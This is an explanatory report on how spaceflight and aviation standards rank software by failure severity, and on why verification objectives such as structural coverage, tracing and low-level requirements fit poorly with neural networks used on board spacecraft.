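# Verifying and validating machine learning in spaceflight systems according to the severity of failure

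## How spaceflight programmes rank software by the harm it could cause

Software assurance in spaceflight is the work of establishing that a spacecraft's programs do what the mission needs and nothing dangerous. No agency has the resources to check every program equally thoroughly, so space agencies and aviation regulators rank software by the harm its failure could do and require more checking for the higher ranks. NASA, civil aviation and the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) each have their own ranking scheme. The European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and European industry write common standards through ECSS.

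Engineers built these schemes for programs that people write line by line. Machine learning instead produces programs by fitting them to data, and such programs have begun to reach spacecraft. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) reports more than 300 ESA studies on artificial intelligence, with the operational systems mainly on the ground and the first flight tests complete. Whether the old ranks still suit such programs depends first on what the ranks measure.

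### Verification, validation and the learned model

Verification means checking that a product meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements, and the product built to them, serve the intended use. Suppose a program must close a propellant valve when the pressure in a tank reaches 20 bar. To verify it, engineers show that the valve closes at 20 bar and within the required time. To validate it, they show that closing the valve at 20 bar protects the tank. If the tank bursts at 18 bar, the program can pass verification but will fail validation.

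NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D (NASA, 2022), describe verification as confirming that "you built it right" and validation as confirming that "you built the right thing". The European standard for software product assurance, ECSS-Q-ST-80C Rev.2 (ECSS, 2025), by contrast, defines validation as confirming that the final product implements the requirements correctly and completely. It defines verification as confirming that each activity starts from adequate specifications and inputs, and that its outputs are correct and consistent with them. A test that NASA classes as verification can therefore be classed as validation in a European plan. From here on, this report uses NASA's definitions, which come from the IEEE standard on verification and validation.

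For NASA, assurance includes verification and validation, along with all the other planned activities that ensure that software and the process behind it conform to requirements, standards and procedures. ECSS stresses the result, which is confidence that the delivered software conforms to what the customer required. Because confidence comes in degrees, it makes sense to require more of it when lives depend on the software.

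A learned model is a function whose numerical parameters come from training on data rather than from a programmer. Write the function as f_θ(x), where x is an input such as a camera image and θ is the list of parameters, which in a neural network can run to millions. The developers choose the general form of the function and collect n examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ. An optimisation procedure then searches for the parameters that make the average error on those examples small:

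θ* = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here L is the loss function, which measures how far an output is from the correct answer. (Some training methods do not use correct answers, but they also fit parameters to data.) Developers usually freeze the parameters after training and load them onto the spacecraft as a file of numbers. Most of the difficulty in assuring a learned model arises because the formula has no term for inputs outside the n examples.

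A learned model on a spacecraft is ranked like any other program, even if it is only a file of numbers, because ECSS and NASA both include data in their definitions of software. ECSS defines software as a set of instructions and data that runs on a processing unit, and a note to the definition gives the configuration data of a neural network as an example. Its list of processing units includes chips designed for neural networks.

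### The European categories

European projects rank software in steps, and in the first step they consider only the consequences of failure. The safety standard ECSS-Q-ST-40C Rev.1 (ECSS, 2017) sorts these consequences into four levels of severity, which cover both safety (harm to people, property and the environment) and dependability (damage to the mission).

| Severity | Safety consequences | Dependability consequences |
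|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Loss of life; life-threatening or permanently disabling injury or illness; loss of the system, of a crewed vehicle that interfaces with it, or of launch site facilities; severe environmental harm | A failure that spreads (only for analysis below system level) |
| 2. Critical | Temporarily disabling injury or temporary occupational illness; major damage to another flight system, ground facilities or property; major environmental harm | Loss of mission |
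| 3. Major | None | Major mission degradation |
| 4. Minor or negligible | None | Minor mission degradation or any other effect |

Engineers then assign each function, or job the system has to do, the severity of the worst hazardous event it can cause. They have to consider what happens if the function fails outright, runs late, runs out of sequence, gives a degraded result or starts when it should not. At this stage they may not lower the severity because a backup exists. ECSS numbers the function criticalities with Roman numerals, and a function that could cause a catastrophic outcome has criticality I even if it has backups.

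The scheme ranks software only after that. Each software product takes its rank from the most critical function it implements, as Ansys, a vendor of engineering software, also explains in its guide to the scheme. Backups do count at this stage, and a compensating provision lowers the category by one step. Such a provision is hardware, other software or an operating procedure that prevents or contains the harm if the first software fails.

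| Criticality of the function | Category with no compensating provision | Category with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| I (catastrophic) | A | B |
| II (critical) | B | C |
| III (major) | C | D |
| IV (minor or negligible) | D | D |

ECSS calls software in category A, B or C critical software. For example, if a program alone fires a crew capsule's parachute, and a late release would kill the crew, the program belongs in category A. It drops to category B if a pressure switch that shares nothing with the program would also fire the parachute in time.

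A project can claim this credit only if it demonstrates that the provision works in the conditions where the program could fail, and that it has time to act. If the provision is software, it takes the category that matches the harm it prevents, so a software backup for the parachute would be in category A. The demand for the most thorough checking therefore moves to the backup, which matters for any model that is hard to check thoroughly. An older handbook on software dependability and safety (ECSS, 2017) describes the use of compensating provisions as a potential refinement of the basic classification, which suggests that the credit is decided project by project rather than given automatically.

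### NASA's classes, and a separate decision on safety

NASA starts by considering what the software is for. NPR 7150.2D, in effect from 8 March 2022 to 8 March 2027, defines six software classes based on five factors: how the agency uses the software, how much its major programmes depend on it, how much people depend on it, how complex it is, and how much the agency has invested.

| Class | Software it covers |
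|---|---|
| A | Flight and ground software that a crewed mission needs to operate its vehicle, keep the crew in a safe and habitable environment, or achieve its primary objectives |
| B | Software that an uncrewed mission needs to operate its vehicle or achieve its primary objectives; also software for large aircraft unique to NASA |
| C | Software for a single non-primary instrument, for mission data analysis or for secondary objectives; small satellites, sounding rockets and major facilities |
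| D | Ground tools for engineering and for secondary science analysis; research software with minor consequences |
| E | Software that explores a design concept and supports no test, flight or operation |
| F | Business and general information technology |

The project manager classifies each system and subsystem, choosing the higher class where more than one seems to apply. Engineering and safety authorities must both agree with the result. Under NASA's online software engineering handbook, software that flies but has nothing to do with the mission, such as that in an astronaut's own music player, stays outside Class A. The handbook also allows a prototype of a flight system to start in Class E, but once a programme decides to fly it, even as a test, the software needs the class of its new use. This rule is relevant to learned models, which often begin as research experiments.

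A program's class indicates little about how dangerous its failure would be. A program on a crewed vehicle can belong to Class A because it is essential to a primary science objective, even if its failure would hurt nobody. NASA therefore decides separately whether each software component is safety-critical. The project applies criteria from another NASA standard, NASA-STD-8739.8B, by tracing the software to a hazard analysis. Software is safety-critical if it causes or contributes to a hazard, controls a function that the hazard analysis identifies, mitigates a hazard or the damage from one, or detects and reports a hazardous state and takes corrective action.

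The last group includes monitoring and protective software, so a program that only detects and responds to problems can be as safety-critical as the program that causes them. The two decisions give each system two labels, which together determine its minimum requirements. Most combinations are possible, but safety-critical software cannot remain in Class E. If a project finds that its Class E software is safety-critical, the software moves up to Class D or higher.

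### Civil aviation's levels and their hourly targets

Spacecraft do not have to follow civil aviation's rules, but aviation has gone further than spaceflight in attaching numbers to severity, and the working group behind ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* drew on aviation's work. The main document for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. It defines five assurance levels, which determine how many development and checking objectives software must meet. Level A is the strictest.

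The level follows from a safety assessment of the whole aircraft. Engineers list the failure conditions, meaning the states of the aircraft that one or more failures could bring about, and classify each by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. Regulators pair each class with a limit on average probability per flight hour. For large passenger aircraft the limits are these:

| Level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
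|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 (10⁻⁹) |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a small number of occupants | 1 in 10,000,000 (10⁻⁷) |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
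| E | No safety effect | None on safety | None |

Regulators' guidance explains how they arrived at the figure of 10⁻⁹. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, a number they acknowledge is arbitrary. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would experience a given catastrophic condition about once in 330 years.

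The targets are a matter of policy and vary with the kind of aircraft. For the smallest single-engine aeroplanes, American regulators have accepted 10⁻⁶ per hour for a catastrophic condition. The targets do not apply as directly to spaceflight, because a limit per hour suits a function that runs all the time. On a three-year mission of some 26,000 hours, a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about one chance in 38,000 of happening. For a manoeuvre that happens once and lasts an hour, it is more natural to limit the probability that the manoeuvre fails.

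The three schemes also use letters and severity terms differently. ECSS counts the loss of one life as catastrophic. In aviation, a failure that kills one passenger but leaves the aircraft and everyone else safe is ordinarily hazardous, one level lower. A backup can lower an ECSS category, while a NASA class depends first on the kind of mission. NASA also uses the same letters to rank payloads by acceptable risk, and software on a Class D payload is normally Class C software. A statement that a model has flown as "class C" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scheme.

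### Severity, probability and authority

The ranking schemes treat three properties of software differently: how bad the result of a failure could be, how often the software fails, and how much it can do without a person's consent. A good deal of confusion about machine learning comes from arguing about one of these properties as though it settled another.

Risk combines the severity of a failure with its probability. Engineers can often estimate both for hardware, because tests and service records show how quickly parts wear out and break. Software does not wear out. A fault is present from the time someone introduces it, and the program fails whenever an input triggers it. How often that happens depends on the inputs the software receives during the mission, which nobody knows fully in advance. ECSS (2023) therefore concludes, in its training material on software assurance, that nobody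 can demonstrate by analysis that software meets a numerical safety target. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, similarly states that the probability of a single software function failing is difficult to determine at best and cannot be estimated from past data.

Software ranking therefore leaves out probability and uses severity to decide how much work the developers must do. Under the European dependability standard, ECSS-Q-ST-30C, a project may not use an estimated probability of software failure to choose the software's category. In aviation, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to the aircraft's failure condition. Developing a program to Level A does not show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, and no calculation derives a failure rate from the level. Pairing Level A with the 10⁻⁹ limit is a convention, though one long used in airline service.

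For most hazards, the European safety standard limits the harm allowed according to the number of failures. No single system failure or operator error may have critical or catastrophic consequences, and no combination of two independent failures or errors may have catastrophic consequences. Failures that share a cause count as one, which matters for software because two computers running identical programs can fail together on the same input.

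A learned model's error rate has no bearing on the severity of its failures, although developers routinely measure it on test data, which makes it tempting to bring probability back into the ranking. If a wrong answer can kill, the function remains catastrophic whether the model is wrong on one image in a thousand or one in a million. The measured rate also carries over to flight only so far as the test images resemble what the camera will see there. An error rate measures reliability, which ECSS's training material separates from safety. The program that always closes its valve at 20 bar on the weak tank is perfectly reliable, but it will destroy the tank.

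The remaining property is authority, which MIL-STD-882E most clearly rates on a separate scale. Its five software control categories describe what the software can do to dangerous equipment and who or what can stop it. The Department of Defense combines the control category with the severity of the possible mishap (catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible) to give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 calls for the most thorough analysis and testing.

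| Control category | What the software can do | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to detect a fault and intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with time for an independent safety mechanism to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
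| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that need another party to complete them, with independent protection against each hazard; or supplies information for critical decisions, with the same protection | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but no operator action is necessary to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety-related information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

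The index depends on both the software's authority and the harm it could cause. It moves from 1 to 5 down the catastrophic column as the software's authority shrinks, and from 1 to 4 along the top row, where the software has complete authority, as the possible harm shrinks. The semi-autonomous row also includes some software that only shows a reading and leaves the decision to a person. The Department of Defense ranks such a display alongside software that works the controls if the person must act immediately and has no other information.

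The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a scale of authority specifically for artificial intelligence. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines three levels, each with two parts. At Level 1, the system assists a person by helping them take in information (1A) or supporting a decision (1B). At Level 2, the person and system work as a team. The system either carries out tasks that the person directs (2A), or decides and acts under supervision, with the person able to take over (2B). At Level 3, advanced automation, the system decides and acts by itself, and a person steps in only when alerted (3A) or not at all (3B).

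An EASA AI level, like a control category, does not indicate how severe a failure would be. A Level 1 system that advises a pilot where to land in an emergency could contribute to a catastrophe, while a Level 3B system might only run the cabin lights. EASA therefore separates the AI level from the assurance level, and both influence how much evidence an applicant must supply. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* likewise presents EASA's autonomy classification separately from its own software criticality table.

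The European space categories do not rate authority separately, but they account for it indirectly by counting an operating procedure as a compensating provision. A program's category can therefore drop by one step if a person has the time and the means to intervene, but not if that person is only formally in charge.

### Three models on board

Three examples, each with a different mixture of severity and authority, will serve to test these schemes.

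A learned model uses carbon dioxide sensor readings from a crewed cabin to predict future concentrations, and either warns the crew or adjusts the air-cleaning equipment itself. Each person breathes out about a kilogram of the gas a day, so the level in a sealed cabin starts to rise as soon as removal stops.

A neural network on a spacecraft approaching a station uses camera images to estimate the range, or distance to the station. The guidance software uses this estimate, perhaps together with a laser or radar measurement, to decide when and how hard to brake.

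A classifier on a science payload selects which of an experiment's recordings to send to Earth, because the radio link cannot carry them all. The spacecraft may overwrite the rest before any scientist sees them.

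## What flight-software standards require, and what fails for a learned model

Once a project has ranked a program, the rank determines how much checking the developers must do. In civil aviation, this means meeting a set of objectives. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* divides the guidance in DO-178C into objectives, suggested activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows they have been satisfied. One objective is that the source code complies with the detailed requirements it was written from. With the regulator's approval, a developer may meet an objective another way, and anyone who wants to certify a learned model will depend heavily on this freedom.

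### How the demands grow

The number of objectives rises sharply from Level D to Level C, then slowly up to Level A. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the totals in the table below. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that the person who checks an item cannot be the person who produced it. Rapita Systems, a vendor of software testing tools, lists three more of these objectives at each of Levels A to D than another common count does.

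| Level | Objectives | Needing an independent check | What the level adds to the one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 or 30 | MC/DC; checks on compiled code that developers cannot trace to source code |
| B | 69 | 21 or 18 | Decision coverage; three objectives on verifiability and three on fit with the target computer |
| C | 62 | 8 or 5 | Low-level requirements, architecture, source code, statement coverage, fuller planning |
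| D | 26 | 5 or 2 | High-level requirements, tests against them, configuration management, quality assurance |
| E | 0 | 0 | |

These totals fit *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which was written at NASA for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and works out the reasoning behind DO-178C level by level. It lists seven new objectives at Level B, which matches the rise from 62 to 69. It also lists 13 objectives that need an independent check at Level B but not at Level C, and both counts of objectives requiring independence rise by 13 at that step.

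At Level D, developers show that the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, correctly refine the system requirements, and that the finished program meets those high-level requirements. At Level C, they must also write low-level requirements, which state how the software will do it in enough detail to code from directly. They check the low-level requirements against the high-level ones, and the source code against the low-level requirements.

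Structural coverage also begins at Level C. Developers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If the tests never reach a piece of code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

To illustrate the three kinds of coverage, suppose a program closes a valve if the pressure is high and the system is armed, or if the crew gives a manual command.

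| Test | Pressure high | Armed | Manual command | Valve closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Test 1 alone executes the instruction that closes the valve, which is enough for the statement coverage required at Level C. Tests 1 and 2 produce both outcomes of the decision, as the decision coverage required at Level B demands. Level A adds MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. Tests 1 and 2 show this for the pressure, tests 1 and 3 for the arming, and tests 3 and 4 for the manual command, so four of the eight combinations are enough. In general, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n independent conditions.

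European space projects follow similar rules but leave more to negotiation. The ECSS standard *Software* (ECSS-E-ST-40C Rev.1, 2025) sets percentages for the highest categories and lets the supplier and customer agree on the others. NASA's rule depends on whether a component is safety-critical, whatever its class.

| Scheme | Statement coverage | Decision coverage | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C Level A | Required | Required | Required |
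| DO-178C Level B | Required | Required | Not required |
| DO-178C Level C | Required | Not required | Not required |
| DO-178C Levels D and E | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| ECSS category A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ECSS category B | 100% | 100% | By agreement |
| ECSS categories C and D | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| NASA safety-critical components | Follows from MC/DC | Follows from MC/DC | 100% |

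In all four ECSS categories, a supplier who can justify why tests cannot reach some of the code may cover that code by analysis, inspection or design review. In category A, the supplier must also reach 100% coverage of the compiled code if the compiler has rearranged the program so much that nobody can trace the compiled code back to the source.

NASA also limits code complexity. The NASA rules quoted in Tashakkor's *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA* require 100% MC/DC and a cyclomatic complexity of 15 or lower for every safety-critical component. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, which equals the number of simple decision points plus one. A project that misses either target needs a waiver with a written rationale. Tashakkor counts 101 project requirements in the whole directive for Classes A and B, 93 for Class C, 65 for Class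 D and 12 for Class E. Projects can ask the responsible technical authority for relief from a requirement. If the relief would increase the risk to human life, the people who would bear that risk must formally agree to it, according to *SWE-139*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook.

NASA recommends, but does not require, that someone other than the developer design and run the MC/DC tests. Separate requirements cover independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which an outside organisation examines the software. A project that has IV&V must ensure that an IV&V execution plan exists, hand over its work products and respond to the findings. ECSS lets each project decide whether independent verification is warranted. If it is, the customer must ensure that the organisation doing the work has enough independence and authority.

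### Going through the objectives for a neural network

A neural network on a spacecraft consists of inference code and a file of parameters produced by training. The inference code is an ordinary program that multiplies inputs by parameters, adds up the results and passes them on. Most of the objectives written for conventional software suit this code, but few are much use for the parameters.

| Objectives in DO-178C | From level | For a neural network |
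|---|---|---|
| Planning | D, more at C | Works, if the plans also cover data and training |
| High-level requirements agree with the system requirements and trace to them | D | Works; they can state the accuracy needed and the conditions in which it applies |
| The program meets its high-level requirements and withstands abnormal inputs | D | Tests can show it for the inputs tried |
| The program suits its target computer; partitions keep programs apart | D | Works |
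| The parameter file is correct and complete | D | Completeness is easy to check; correctness has nothing to compare the values with |
| Configuration management, quality assurance, contact with the regulator | D | Works |
| Low-level requirements are accurate and agree with the high-level ones | C | No equivalent for the parameters |
| The architecture agrees with the high-level requirements | C | Works for the software around the network |
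| The source code complies with the low-level requirements and traces to them | C | Works for the inference code |
| Statement coverage | C | The network passes whatever it has learned |
| Decision coverage and MC/DC | B and A | The network passes whatever it has learned |

The main division in the table is between Levels D and C. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) examines the Level D objectives in detail and finds that a project can meet them if it follows the paper's proposed workflow. Meeting them doesn't require anyone to understand the model's parameters, because the high-level requirements are ordinary text, engineers write the tests from that text, and they build and load the program and its parameter file as they would any other software.

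Timing is often easier to check for a network than for conventional software. ECSS requires suppliers to show that every task will meet its deadline in the worst case, first with a model of the design and later with measurements on representative equipment. Many algorithms take longer on difficult inputs, but a simple feedforward network does the same arithmetic on every image. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons performs 500,000 multiplications whether the image shows a station or empty space. The memory it needs is equally predictable, since its 500,500 parameters, including one offset per neuron, take up about 2 megabytes at four bytes each.

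The hardware can undo some of this advantage. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) point out in *ML meets aerospace* that chips designed for machine learning may have several cores and may start work speculatively, before it is clear whether the result will be needed, which makes their timing harder to predict. Vendors are also reluctant to disclose how the chips work internally. Running the network on a processor already approved for aviation avoids the problem but leaves less computing power and memory.

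Configuration management works well for a learned model, but it must cover more than it does for conventional software. A project must control the training data, the training program and its settings, as well as the parameters, because it needs all of them to reproduce the network. Several of NASA's rules apply to the parameter file with little change. Developers must write acceptance tests for data sent up to a spacecraft, which would include a retrained network. Safety-critical and mission-critical software must also detect accidental changes to memory and recover to a safe state. Radiation in space can flip bits in memory, and a checksum over the parameters would detect such a change even though nobody can interpret their values.

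DO-178C refers to a companion document, DO-330, for software tools. A development tool needs qualification if a project uses it to replace or shorten a required process without checking its output. There are five qualification levels, and the level required depends on the assurance level of the software and on whether the tool could introduce an error or only fail to find one. Qualification works for the tool that converts a trained network into a form suited to the flight computer, because engineers can run both versions of the network on the same inputs and compare the results.

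Other machine learning tools do not fit these groups as neatly. Luettig and colleagues give the example of a program that manages data sets. It may produce no flight software, automate no process and detect no errors, but the assurance of the network relies on it. The training program does write part of the flight software, so it falls into the strictest group unless somebody verifies its output, and nobody knows how to verify a trained network thoroughly. Qualifying the training program would show that it minimises the loss function correctly, but a network with a small loss on its training examples can still behave badly on others.

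### Requirements, tracing and review

Standards bodies recognised early that their documents might not suit learned models. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a statement of concerns numbered AIR6988 and published in Europe as EUROCAE ER-022, reviews the software, hardware and system standards used to approve safety-critical aircraft and ground systems. It assesses whether those standards are compatible with how developers typically build learned models, and outlines what a new standard would need.

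For software, the main obstacle is the low-level requirement. In a conventional program, an engineer can write that a function must return zero when its input is negative, a programmer can implement this in two lines, and a reviewer can check the code against the requirement. In a neural network, engineers don't choose the individual parameter values. Luettig and colleagues describe a learned model's behaviour as specified only indirectly, through data sets, performance metrics and algorithms.

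One of two candidates to fill the gap is data. Luettig and colleagues suggest that it can serve as the low-level requirements, since developers refine the high-level requirements into specific data sets, training settings and metrics. They concede that a gap remains between these requirements and what the network does. A set of 100,000 labelled images specifies the right answer only for those images, and the trained network determines the output for any other image.

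*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a Level C case study, uses the trained network itself in place of low-level requirements. It draws on DO-331, the DO-178C supplement for model-based software development, and uses tests of the network to meet the objectives for verifying low-level requirements. The paper therefore also calls for a check that the test cases are correct. This approach is workable, but it loses a benefit of low-level requirements, which is that a person can read them and predict what the code should do before running it. With the trained network in their place, the only way to find out what it should do is to run it, and the tests end up comparing the network with the high-level requirements, as they already did at Level D.

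How much this loss matters depends on what low-level requirements contribute to safety. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the main argument that software is acceptably safe at both Level C and Level D is that the high-level requirements correctly refine the system requirements and the program meets the high-level requirements. They moved low-level requirements into a separate argument about whether belief in the main argument is justified, and several DO-178C experts agreed. On this view, a neural network without low-level requirements could still be safe, but its developers would have to justify the same confidence by other means. This is probably the best case for allowing substitutes, but it does not show that either of the two candidates is good enough.

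Tracing fails at the same point. ECSS requires suppliers to trace the detailed design to the architecture and the code to the design, and to justify any part they cannot trace. These rules exist partly to catch unintended functions. If a programmer leaves a debugging command in the flight software, a reviewer who follows the links will find specific lines of code that no requirement accounts for.

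A reviewer cannot trace unintended behaviour in a neural network to particular lines of code. Suppose that throughout the training images, the station's lights look brighter as the spacecraft gets closer. The docking network might learn to judge range partly from brightness, and would then report the wrong range if a lamp failed. This reliance on brightness would be spread over thousands of parameters that also do useful work. A reviewer could not pick out the unexplained parameters and remove them, because none of the parameters can be explained individually.

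Reviewers can still inspect the inference code and any source code that another AI system wrote. ECSS counts code from generative AI as manually written. A person can read such code and say what it does, which isn't possible with a model's learned weights.

Independent checks are also less useful for a learned model. Of the 13 objectives that gain an independent check at Level B, four refer to low-level requirements by name, and a second reviewer can do little when no such requirements exist. The other nine checks keep some value. For example, an independent reviewer can still check that the network's high-level requirements agree with those of the spacecraft.

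### Full coverage from two inputs

Coverage fails in a different way, since a network passes the test too easily. Most modern networks use an activation function such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Inference code for such a network can be very short:

```
for each layer:
    for each neuron j in the layer:
        z = b[j]
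        for each input i:
            z = z + w[j][i] * x[i]
        if z > 0:
            output[j] = z
        else:
            output[j] = 0
```

Here x is the input to the layer, w holds the weights, and b holds the offsets, or biases. The same few lines run for every neuron. Covering them fully requires z to be positive at least once and not positive at least once. Any run covers the loops, because each one both repeats and ends.

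Two inputs are always enough, as long as some neuron in the first layer has at least one weight that is not zero. Take that neuron's list of weights w and its bias b, and write ‖w‖² for the sum of the squares of the weights. Use the weights themselves, multiplied by a positive number t, as the first input, and the same values with their signs reversed as the second. The neuron then computes:

z₁ = b + t‖w‖² and z₂ = b − t‖w‖²

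If t is larger than |b|/‖w‖², the first value is positive and the second is negative, so the program runs every statement and takes both branches of the decision. The decision has only one condition, so MC/DC requires nothing more than decision coverage.

The weights have little effect on these measures. Suppose training has given a neuron the weights 2 and −1 and the bias 1. With t = 1, the two inputs give z = 6 and z = −4. If the weights are instead 0.3 and 0.8 and the bias is −0.2, all picked at random, inputs constructed the same way give 0.53 and −0.93. Both versions score 100% on all three measures, though the second has learned nothing. In practice, one ordinary photograph is often enough to get the same scores for a network with thousands of neurons, since z will be positive for some neurons and not for others. If the programmer calls a built-in maximum function instead of writing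 the `if`, the source code doesn't contain even that decision.

NASA's limit on cyclomatic complexity is no more informative. The code above has three loops and one `if`, so its complexity is 5, regardless of how many neurons the network has.

Coverage and complexity scores also depend on programming style, and can differ completely between two versions of a network that behave identically. Some tools generate a separate piece of code for each neuron. A network with 1,000 neurons would then contain 1,000 `if` statements, and as a single component it would far exceed NASA's complexity limit of 15. Full decision coverage would need tests that switch each neuron both on and off.

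Going from Level B to Level A adds two objectives, MC/DC and the checks on compiled code, and the network's parameters affect neither. A developer who had somehow satisfied Level B would therefore need more independent checks to reach Level A, but would learn almost nothing new about what the network does. Coverage is still as useful as usual for the software around the network, including the code that prepares its inputs and any monitor that can override it.

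### Counting neurons instead of lines

Researchers have proposed neuron coverage as a substitute. In its simplest form, it is the share of neurons whose output exceeds some threshold for at least one test input. The rationale is that if a test set never activates a third of the neurons, it cannot expose faults in that part of the network, so the testers should look for more varied inputs.

A high neuron-coverage score is much less informative than a low one. In a network with zero biases and an activation threshold of zero, if an input x gives a first-layer neuron the value z, then −x gives it −z. One of the two values is positive unless z is exactly zero. A single pair of opposite inputs therefore activates essentially every first-layer neuron, whether the network is trained or random. This is not guaranteed in later layers, and a higher threshold makes high coverage harder to reach, but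 neither measuring later layers nor raising the threshold connects a neuron's activity with any requirement.

A line of code usually has a purpose that someone can state, and running the line at least exercises that purpose. Neurons work in combination, and the same neuron can contribute to many different outputs. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, and a test set can activate every neuron at least once while trying only a handful of them. Luettig and colleagues report that, in the studies they reviewed, treating neurons like lines of code did not cover behaviour to the same degree. They consider it an open question how to measure whether a learned model has been tested enough. A project could still use neuron coverage to find gaps in its tests, but it would be a mistake to accept 100% neuron coverage where a standard requires 100% MC/DC.

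### What a level promises

Even for conventional software, it is not obvious what a program gains by reaching a higher level. A level prescribes work rather than a failure rate, so anyone who relies on it must believe that the work makes dangerous failures rare enough. DO-178C gives little support for that belief.

Holloway and Graydon looked systematically for why meeting the objectives of DO-178C is sufficient. They wrote out the standard as a structured argument, with the objectives as premises and the conclusion that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. To connect the two, they kept to the wording of DO-178C and its supporting document, DO-248C, and speculated as little as possible. For many groups of objectives, including those on high-level requirements at Level D, they found no reason in either document and could write only that meeting the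 objectives was sufficient for that level. Statement coverage was one of the few objectives for which they did find a reason.

They also found that every difference between the objectives of Levels A and B concerns confidence in the evidence. The main argument for Level A is the same as for Level B, with stronger grounds for believing it. So even on a sympathetic reading, Level A only establishes that people have better reasons to trust the software. Whether its failures also become rarer, and by how much, is an empirical question.

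It is hard to tell from the evidence how much a program's software level affects how often it fails. Aviation has been one of the safest ways to travel for decades, and Luettig and colleagues attribute this to rigorous certification. But redundant equipment, maintenance and trained pilots also keep aircraft safe. To isolate the effect of the software level, researchers would need failure counts for comparable programs that were built to different levels and flown in similar conditions. Such programs are rare because the level depends on what a program does, so programs at different levels, such as flight controls and cabin lighting, differ in much more than the number of objectives their developers met.

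Spaceflight provides a clearer reason to doubt that rigour in development can determine software's failure rate. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after guidance software carried over from Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal velocity. Tashakkor cites Ariane 5 as a case where engineers had not tested reused software to the standard its new use required. The code had the same development history on both rockets, but the range of inputs had changed, and with it the chance of failure.

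Defenders of DO-178C can reply that it relies on a separate safety process to examine the whole aircraft and put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. If those requirements are complete, a program that meets them is safe, so the software standard only has to ensure that the program meets them. Holloway and Graydon accept this reasoning within aviation, but stress that correctness and safety are different things elsewhere. They think some critics of the standard seem unaware that it depends on the separate safety process. Defenders can make the same argument about the Ariane example, since a proper safety process would have updated the requirements for the new trajectory.

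A second defence rests on experience. Such standards record practices that specialists from industry, tool vendors and universities have agreed on. The specialists may be unable to prove that 71 objectives is the right number, but the industry has long relied on these practices, and its record of safe service is some evidence that they work, even without a controlled comparison.

Both defences are much weaker for a learned model. The defence from requirements needs a link from the requirements to everything the software does, and for a network that link depends on data that cover only part of what it will encounter. The defence from experience needs a history of use, but Luettig and colleagues describe a circular problem in which developers need certification before they can fly, while regulators need flying experience before they can establish which practices deserve certification.

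An alternative is to require a measured level of performance, as aviation already does for some equipment. Satellite navigation for visual flight, for instance, must be accurate to within 0.124 nautical miles (about 230 metres) with 95% probability. A network could similarly be required to recognise an object 98% of the time. Tests can check that figure, but the safety of the aircraft depends on what happens in the other 2% of cases.

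Luettig and colleagues identify two options. Regulators could keep the present arrangement, in which the safety assessment sets requirements and the assurance level determines the work. Alternatively, they could add a measured reliability for the learned model to the safety assessment, as they do for hardware. The second option would give the assurance level a corresponding reliability figure, but it would require a method for calculating a learned model's reliability in flight. That remains an open research question, because the model can begin to fail when conditions drift away from its training data, even if its developers made no mistakes.

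## Guidance written for machine learning, and the highest level each document allows

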